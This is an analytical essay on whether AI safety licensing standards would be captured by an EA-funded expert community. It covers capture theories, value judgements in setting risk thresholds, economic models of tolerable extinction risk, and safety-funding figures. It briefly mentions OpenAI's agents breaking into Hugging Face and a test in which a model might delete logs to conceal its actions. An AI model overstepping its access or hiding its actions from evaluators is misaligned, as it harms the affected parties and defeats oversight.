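# The charge that AI safety standards would be written by an ideologically committed expert community

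## What the charge says and what it assumes

An affirmative safety requirement is a rule under which the developer of an AI model must show that the model is safe before training or releasing it. More usually, a company may go ahead until a regulator shows that its product is dangerous. One objection to the requirement concerns the people who would decide what counts as "safe enough". Critics hold that nearly everyone qualified to decide belongs to one small community, which is funded by a few donors and believes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They argue that such people would never be satisfied, so a rule that looks like a licensing scheme would in practice be a ban.

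In September 2026, Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and AI companies and White House officials were arguing over which outside bodies should test advanced models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had raised this objection against some of the candidates, including individuals at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The critics cited their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety research. They also complained that the evaluators were too close to the companies they would be policing. Companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked in the laboratories are well placed to judge what models can do. The two complaints are in tension, because ideologically committed evaluators would fail too many models,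 while evaluators friendly to the companies would pass too many.

### The requirement, the movement and the money

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a requirement might look like. A regulator names categories of risk and sets a threshold for each, below which the risk is acceptable. The developer then presents evidence that its activities keep the risk below that threshold. The evidence can come from the model's outputs, its internal workings, the way it was trained, and the company's practices, such as information security and emergency planning. The proposal is modeled partly on nuclear regulation, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects evidence that a reactor design will suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper gives illustrative thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for a major biological-weapons risk and for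 widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for significant increases in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Its table doesn't specify whether these odds are per model, per year or over some other period, which would make a great difference to a developer trying to meet them.

Proposals vary in severity. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer supplies affirmative evidence of safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is milder and predicts that the requirement will encourage companies to release models in phases and compete to make the best case for safety.

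Effective altruism (EA) is a loose movement of people who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you ought also to give up a good deal to save a child abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Global poverty and factory farming remain large causes for the movement. AI falls under another cause, global catastrophic risk, which gained ground with longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future matter greatly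 to what we should do now. Not all effective altruists hold this view.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and policy staff who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism and with rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could end humanity. But many effective altruists work on other problems, such as malaria, and people can fear AI without being effective altruists. Wasil and colleagues note that the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

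People disagree about who counts as an effective altruist. A participant at an EA conference in New York in October 2026, interviewed by AFP for Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has said she does not identify with the EA label, although she is married to Karnofsky. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, also denies being a member. Critics find these denials too convenient. Still, it is hard to establish what "they" believe when the movement has no leader or membership roll. The few available surveys suggest a fairly uniform group. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites one from 2024 in which 70% of respondents leaned left and the average age was 32.4.

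When critics speak of "a few donors", they usually mean Coefficient Giving first. This grant-maker grew out of GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, Yáñez-Richards (2026) names Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, as another patron of effective altruism.

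### Five premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the charge rests on five premises.

1. *Discretion.* Evidence alone does not fix what counts as "safe enough", so whoever sets the threshold has latitude.
2. *Funding.* The qualified experts depend on a few like-minded donors.
3. *Belief.* These experts share convictions that push them to refuse approval.
4. *Placement.* They hold, or would hold, the posts in which people write and apply the criteria.
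5. *Safeguards.* Nothing in the process would correct for all this.

Therefore an affirmative safety requirement would work as a ban.

Critics seldom lay out the charge this way. More often they name a grant or a marriage and leave the reader to infer the rest. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the student paper The Stanford Review, is an example. It uses old forum accounts, former employers, donors and spouses to connect EA to the outside investigators of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These ties could support Funding and Placement. But the article disputes none of the investigation's findings, and it allows that the slowdown it objects to might well reduce existential risk. Even if the ties show that these people know each other, they don't establish Belief, which is needed to conclude that these people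 would refuse a safe model.

Funding is the only premise the argument doesn't need. If the experts held the same convictions and the same posts without being paid, the result would be the same. Funding helps explain why the convictions are uniform and why they last. A donor who pays only people who agree with him keeps the field narrow, and an expert who changes her mind may find it hard to go on working in it. A single dominant donor is therefore a reason to look for shared belief, but not proof of it. The other four premises are all necessary. Without Discretion, the judges' opinions couldn't affect the outcome, and without Placement, the experts would only be commentators. Safeguards is needed because, even if the other premises were all true, the conclusion might still not follow if there were a right of appeal or a panel that the critics helped to choose.

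For the standards to amount to a ban, the experts' beliefs would also have to be strong enough to make them reject almost every model, including those a sensible outsider would pass. Experts who were merely cautious would only slow things down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI "czar", made a more modest claim in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his warning that a new agency would leave models in long queues for testing and approval, and would handicap the United States against China (the DMV is the office that licenses American drivers). A long enough queue would come close to a ban, because the industry's products become outdated within months.

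A second argument reaches the same conclusion regardless of who the judges are. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a single national or international effort to build artificial general intelligence, recommends strict adherence to an affirmative safety standard. It also concedes that watertight safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a system is safe, may be impossible for very advanced models before they are trained. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced anything that would add much to an argument for safety. The science has moved since then, but suppose that the gap persists. A strict rule would then stop development even if the judges were insurance actuaries, so a critic who fears a ban for this reason is objecting to the rule. The expert community matters when the evidence is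 suggestive but incomplete, because approval then depends a good deal on the temperament of whoever gives it.

### Four accusations that travel together

The charge is ideological capture, which means that people who share a worldview control a rule-making body, whether or not they profit financially. A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 contained a blunt version, that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, also report that a Democratic donor with money in an AI company called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. Someone can hold a similar view and still want more regulation. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks the reader to imagine that America had left drones largely unregulated and, instead of paying aviation engineers to study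 collisions, had paid new graduates and hobby bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Greenwood's complaint is that the wrong people have become the experts, not that there is too much regulation.

Political scientists use the neutral term "epistemic community" for a group of this sort. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Peter Haas defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for valid knowledge, and a policy project. Governments turn to such networks when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and Haas thought the results were often good, as in the protection of the ozone layer. The AI safety community fits his description well, but this is not in itself a criticism, since ozone chemists fit it too.

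The legal scholar James Kwak comes closer to the critics' worry with what he called "cultural capture" in a 2014 essay on the financial crisis. He argued that regulators can come to see the world as bankers do without any bribe or promise of a job, because they identify with the bankers, look up to them, or move in the same circles. Combining Kwak's mechanism with Haas's community gives roughly ideological capture. One difference is that the regulators Kwak described absorbed the industry's outlook and became lenient.

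An older suspicion is that regulation protects incumbents, which can happen without anyone being ideologically committed. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry will as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for its own benefit, for instance to keep new firms out. Economists call this regulatory capture. In 1983 Bruce Yandle added the parable of the bootleggers and the Baptists, who both want the law to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they would have no legal competition that day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the parable to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies who would profit from a protected cartel as the bootleggers. He also suggested that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for raising the alarm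 is probably a bootlegger too. This makes the parable less useful, because the same reasoning would make a profiteer of every paid advocate for any cause.

In October 2025, while still in his White House post, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the quarrel to Anthropic's support for California's Senate Bill 53. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed a state law only because Congress had failed to produce a federal one. He also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone, and that he wanted to avoid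 the reactive, restrictive regulation that the nuclear industry got. Senate Bill 53 imposes transparency duties and protects whistleblowers. It does not require anyone to certify that a model is safe enough, so the episode is poor evidence about what an affirmative safety requirement would do.

It does raise the question of sincerity. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thinks many of these beliefs are genuine, that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals, and that governments should not let them form "a safety cartel". Because Yandle's two characters can be the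 same person, sincerity is no defence against this accusation, and proof of a commercial motive does not show that the stated fear is false.

A separate line of criticism holds that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does now. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres place EA and longtermism in a family of ideologies that they trace to Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that these ideologies drive both the race to build general AI and the fear of it, while people suffer from existing systems. Müller and Spielkamp make a narrower case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. In the reasoning they criticize, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically endless number of future people, outweighs any harm that falls only on the living. They object that this calculation cannot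 account for rights and dignity, and that its probability is a guess expressed as a number. In their view, the calculation looks neutral only because everyone opposes extinction.

This is a fair objection to one style of longtermist reasoning, but it applies less to people who think the danger is near and large. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI, and anyone who believes a figure like that can be frightened without counting future generations. Their list of example risks also includes discrimination and misinformation. Industry's proposals are more open to the objection. According to a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, these proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda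 Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

Conflict of interest, finally, is a financial, career or personal stake that could sway a judgement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all of them. He asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity had a name like "Carboniferous Giving". The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines a standard that an association of evaluators wrote for its own members. One of its questions is whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, and a person with a job offer from the developer can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months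 as relevant. Bak-Coleman's complaint does not depend on what anyone believes about extinction.

### Different faults, different errors

The four accusations would show up in different places.

| Accusation | Who would benefit | Error to expect in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological capture | Nobody, in money | Too strict, whoever built the model |
| Protection of incumbents | Large developers | Large firms can meet it and small ones cannot |
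| Displacement of present harms | Sellers of today's harmful systems | Elaborate on catastrophe, thin on discrimination or fraud |
| Conflict of interest | The developer with the ties | Too lax towards that developer |

The incumbent's advantage comes mostly from fixed costs. If a safety case cost $50 million, it would take all the money of a start-up that had raised that amount, but less than a tenth of one per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which Kahn puts at a rate of $65 billion. In a post that Kahn describes, Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier firms down and favour smaller competitors. He also says that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, which anyone can check against the text of a bill.

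An incumbent would have little reason to want a true ban, since its investors are paying for the next model. The exception is a ban that stops new development but leaves existing models on sale, because it would lock in the lead of whichever company was ahead when it took effect. A critic can therefore accuse Anthropic of wanting both to stop AI and to own it without contradicting himself, but he needs to say which kind of ban he means.

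A conflict of interest can also give an evaluator a reason to be harsh, as when the evaluator has ties to a company's competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in the research firm Goodfire in 2025, and that OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor of its own systems in November 2026. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that it still holds the stake. But harshness towards one developer is not enough to show that an evaluator is ideologically committed, because ties to a rival could also explain it.

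METR is the hard case because both suspicions apply to it. On its website, METR lists among its funders pooled funds run by groups close to EA. It says it has accepted no money from AI companies but acknowledges using significant amounts of their models for free. It has also disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", a remark quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). A critic worried about ideology would expect METR's donors to make it fail every developer, whereas Gyges expects its staff's social ties to make it go easy on Anthropic. Gyges thinks the donors add to this problem, because the main funders of Coefficient Giving have invested in Anthropic and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Karnofsky, works there. Gyges grants that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving. But if the argument is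 even partly right, EA money would be a reason to expect leniency towards at least one developer, which is the reverse of what the charge assumes.

The ties, then, do not show which way METR would err, but its verdicts might. If conviction shapes them, METR should be as hard on Anthropic as on a developer where its staff know nobody. If friendship does, METR should judge Anthropic's models more favourably than they deserve. The two pressures could also cancel out, making METR look fair even though both were biasing it. The one piece of direct testimony is in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise, for example by offering participants a "silent exit option". METR's need for access to the companies is therefore a pull towards leniency, separate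 from the donors and the friendships.

An affirmative safety requirement would remove the pressure on evaluators to be lenient in order to keep their access. An evaluator with legal authority does not need an invitation, and the developer cannot proceed without its approval. Evaluators would keep their friendships and convictions, and would have far more power to act on them. So leniency among today's invited evaluators is weaker evidence against the charge than it first appears. Severity would be stronger evidence for the charge, because an evaluator who is severe now risks losing access.

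## Why "safe enough" is partly a value judgement

Philosophers of science debated the Discretion premise long before anyone proposed licensing AI models. They call the problem inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when you accept or reject a claim on incomplete evidence. Evidence is always incomplete, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and a sensible person will ask for more when a mistake would do more damage.

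### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. Using examples from industrial quality control, he noted that we would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of stamped belt buckles is not defective, because an error about the drug could kill people. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that figure high enough.

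In the best-known reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That probability might be high enough to justify injecting pet monkeys but too low for children, so a single verdict of "accepted" can't serve both the vet and the doctor. In his view, the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide. Rudner had anticipated this argument and objected that anyone who reports a probability has thereby accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

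If Jeffrey's position were applied to AI, evaluators would estimate the chance of a catastrophe and an elected body would decide what chance is tolerable. If this worked, the evaluators' worldview would matter much less. Separating the two roles is harder for a general-purpose model than for a vaccine, because the same model is released to vets, doctors and everyone else at once, and one approval has to cover all of their uses.

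Heather Douglas objects that values enter before there is any probability to report. Her example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) is a set of microscope slides from a 1978 Dow Chemical study, in which toxicologists fed dioxin to rats for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists read the slides for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. For the last reading, the seven experts could not agree on the borderline cases and settled them by majority vote. Calling every doubtful slide benign will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and calling them all malignant will make it look more dangerous. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading.

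Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, since any leaning would then affect the dosed and undosed animals equally. It could not fully work here, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats also showed signs of acute poisoning that any pathologist would recognise. Regulators saw only the totals and could not undo the judgements behind them. Douglas adds that scientists speak with authority and others act on what they say, so they have the same duty as anyone else to consider what happens if they are wrong.

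AI evaluators have to interpret ambiguous evidence. If a model deletes a log file during a test, they must decide whether to count that as concealment or housekeeping. They must also decide whether a determined criminal could get a dangerous answer out of a model when testers have failed to do so in two weeks. These judgements go into the risk estimate, but a legislator who receives "1 in 50,000" cannot see them.

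One way to tell judgement from prejudice is the distinction Douglas draws in her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, between two roles that a value can play. In its direct role, a value is itself a reason for a decision, which is proper when someone chooses a research topic and improper when they decide what is true. In its indirect role, it affects only how much uncertainty they will accept. On this account, an evaluator who wants stronger evidence because a mistake could kill millions is doing her job, while one who records an ambiguous test as a failure because she wants AI stopped has corrupted the result. But the two may write the same report. Fagan, in a review of the book, notes that better evidence reduces the uncertainty and so leaves less room for values, which means Douglas's argument supports keeping social values to a minimum about as well as it supports letting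 them in. For a regulator, this is a reason to spend money on better tests.

Philosophers still dispute how far the argument applies. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that in practice they cannot communicate their findings without value judgements. Brian MacGillivray has defended the value-free ideal for risk assessment. Replying in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can settle. On all of these views, evidence can still limit experts' discretion, though it does so less where data are thin.

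### How other fields chose a number

Engineers have faced the same question, phrased as "how safe is safe enough?". In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr tried to infer the answer from the risks society already tolerated. He compared accident statistics with benefits and estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate 30 activities and technologies, and found that they thought most current risks too high. This damages Starr's method, because people may put up with risks they never agreed to. The participants' tolerance also varied with qualities other than the size of the risk, such as how familiar and dreadful it seemed. A catastrophe from AI would be involuntary, unfamiliar and dreadful,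 so a panel of ordinary citizens might well set a strict limit too.

Aviation regulators require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they read as less than once in a billion flight hours. They started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave an allowance of one per ten million hours, which they divided among the hundred or so ways they assumed an aircraft could fail catastrophically. The figure depends on a choice as well as on engineering, because the regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse than old ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its choice more openly in 1986, when it set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than a tenth of one per cent to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. Douglas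 reports that, for chemicals that damage DNA, American regulators set the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer at 1 in 1,000,000.

No physical law determines any of these numbers. But once officials had published them, an inspector who disliked nuclear power could no longer apply a private standard without someone noticing. Engineers could also base their estimates on observed failures, because aircraft parts fail often enough to count. Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction this way. Even if testers could safely reproduce a harm, they would need about 240,000 independent trials without a single occurrence to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 80,000 trials.

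### A worked threshold

A simple example shows where values affect the decision and where they stop mattering. Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse one model. Let p be the probability that approval leads to human extinction, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit if all goes well. A simple rule is to approve if p × L is less than B, so the threshold for acceptable risk is p* = B/L.

Suppose B is $1 trillion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US government agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. If each of the 8 billion people now alive is valued at $10 million, L is $80,000 trillion and p* is 1 in 80,000. A longtermist might count a trillion people, most of them not yet born, and then p* is 1 in 10 million.

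An expert who puts p at 1 in 100,000 would approve the model under the first threshold and refuse it under the second, so her decision depends on her values. A colleague who puts p at 5%, near the median answer in one large survey of AI researchers, would refuse under both because of his beliefs about the danger. He would keep refusing unless the benefit exceeded $4,000 trillion, which is more than thirty years of the world's economic output.

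The first threshold is already strict, even though it counts only people alive today. It is close to the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for widespread loss of control. Jones reaches a similar result by asking how much to spend on prevention. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk was worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. So a critic cannot infer that longtermists wrote a standard just because it is demanding.

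The thresholds depend on the benefit as much as on the loss. If B were $100 trillion, a little less than one year of world output, the first threshold would loosen to 1 in 800. Safety researchers have no special expertise in forecasting the benefit, and an agency that employed only them might well underestimate it.

Economists derive the $10 million from small individual risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 to take on an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. That is weak evidence of what anyone would accept for a large risk of dying, let alone for everyone dying at once. Multiplying $10 million by 8 billion people gives more than a hundred times the world's household wealth. The figure is also based on Americans. Scaled to average world income, it would fall to about a sixth and the threshold would loosen to roughly 1 in 13,000,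 but the regulator would then be counting a poor person's life as worth less than a rich person's.

Some people would refuse to treat extinction as a finite loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, notes that the severity of such an event would appear infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate the assessment. It proposes the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which legally requires a company to keep adding safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. This works well for a chemical plant, but if the loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the company must keep adding safeguards forever. To get a usable answer, someone has to decide what is reasonable, which is the judgement the principle was supposed to avoid.

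### What faster growth might justify

The worked example treats a dollar as worth the same to everybody. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones drops that assumption and asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. The model and figures below come from the 2023 version of the paper, which later appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

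In the simpler of Jones's two models, each further year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is no greater than the growth rate. Jones measures that value in years' worth of consumption. For the average American it is about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional money.

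How fast the value of a year of life rises, measured in years of consumption, depends on the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit. Jones considers yearly risks of 1% and 2%, figures he calls "completely made up". If the risk is 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With γ at 1 that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With γ at 2 it takes four and a half years, people are 57% richer, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start at all, even with γ at 1.

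He avoids them in his second model by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. In this model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

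Two experts who agreed on every fact about AI could therefore differ by a factor of eighteen in the risk they would accept for 10% growth, only because they disagreed about how much a rich person gains from being richer. Jones finds the near-logarithmic results unappealing, and much of economics uses values of γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same pattern when the risk of extinction builds up as consumption grows. Its social planner tolerates very little of that risk when γ is above 1, however fast the growth, and much more when γ is 1 or below.

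Longer lives raise the tolerable risk because their value is not capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. They can also reverse the effect of caring more about the future. When Jones gives the future more weight in the case of infinite consumption, the tolerable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the tolerable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. On these assumptions, a longtermist who expected AI to cure most diseases could accept more risk than anyone else on the committee, contrary to the usual assumption that longtermists are more cautious.

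These percentages are much higher than 1 in 80,000, mainly because the potential benefit is larger. Jones is weighing a permanent change in the growth rate or the death rate, whereas the worked example concerned a trillion dollars from one model. If a society accepted a total risk of 2% and expected to approve a hundred AI models, each could carry a risk of about 1 in 5,000. Jones also points out that his models leave out the option of waiting while research makes AI safer, and that they treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would want lower limits.

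### Who sets the threshold now

Most AI companies do not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe. They use capability thresholds, which require the company to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets a numerical criterion for release: the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it ought to refuse. This measures how the model behaves in a test, but not how much harm its answers would cause.

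The laws are no more exact. California's Senate Bill 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It makes large developers publish the thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm, but it gave no figure for what counted as unreasonable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to write their own criteria for accepting a risk and to include a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists how to determine acceptable risk among the field's unsolved problems. Developers therefore currently hold most of the discretion that critics are afraid to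 give to safety experts.

A legislature could take it away from both by setting p* itself and asking evaluators only to estimate p. This is Jeffrey's division of labour. If the expert who estimates 1 in 100,000 worked under it, her views about future generations could no longer affect the verdict, because Parliament or Congress would have decided whose lives to count and how much weight to give them. Voters could see the number and object to it. Politicians may not welcome this, since few would want to defend in public any chance of killing everyone, however small.

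The split would do much less about the estimate. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that a model's risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that she has misunderstood something and the risk is really 1 in 1,000. Her overall estimate is then about 1 in 91,000, which just passes the first threshold in the worked example. About nine-tenths of that estimate comes from the 1% chance that she is wrong. If she put that chance at 2%, the model would fail. She can't tell from any test result whether 1% or 2% is right, so however precisely a legislature set the threshold, it would still be relying on her temperament.

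## Who funds and trains AI safety researchers

Figures on charitable funding mostly support the Funding premise, that the experts depend on a few like-minded donors. Manifund, a website for public grant proposals, keeps a running list of donors and the amounts they give. The 2025 entries in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) total about $566 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of that, or 72%, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, accounts for 6%.

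| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | For 2025, public grants from two funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly money that other donors give on its advice |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | All causes, though mainly AI |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure includes animal welfare and other causes |
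| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pooled money from more than a dozen donors |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Some of this money comes from donors listed above |
| Total | $566M | $1.85B | |

These totals are rough. Coefficient's public database leaves out some very large grants, including $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports its own total of $351 million for 2025, up from $168 million the year before. That total covers technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), and its description does not mention policy. Using $351 million would lower Coefficient's share only to 69%.

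Funders sometimes distribute money from donors other than the ones they are most associated with. In SFF's main round for 2026, Tallinn contributed $34 million and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, contributed $29 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than $200 million of the money it directed that year, across all its causes, came from donors other than the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That is roughly a fifth of the total. SFF also supports some work outside AI, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI's share of its grants at 86%.

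Most of these donors have roots in effective altruism (EA), though whether they are like-minded is a matter of judgement. Bak-Coleman classes Longview as an EA philanthropy. Jonas Vollmer, one of Macroscopic's founders, has held senior posts in the movement. The Transformative AI Fund, one of the smaller funders, grew out of a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. These three, together with Coefficient and SFF, gave about 95% of the 2025 total.

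Manifund's totals cover only philanthropy. They exclude government budgets, such as that of Britain's AI Security Institute, and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending must therefore be lower than 72%, and it could be much lower, since the companies pay some of the highest salaries in the field.

If every donor gives what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share of the philanthropy should also fall, to 54% in 2026, even though its giving will more than double. By November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI grants, and Longview had taken down the page that announced its $200 million target. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

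### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars

The best-known estimate of total funding comes from a critic, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into "AI existential risk" since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). She took the grant figures from the organisations' websites and two public databases, and left out work on nearer-term problems such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. In a later post on X, she raised the estimate to between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion by adding $665 million for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

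That sum mixes money spent with money received. Most of the $665 million was cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI in 2021, and an institute can hold such a gift for decades. Manifund lists only about $7 million in grants from FLI in 2025, although FLI also pays for its own campaigns. The half-billion figure is a better guide to what donors had paid out by 2023.

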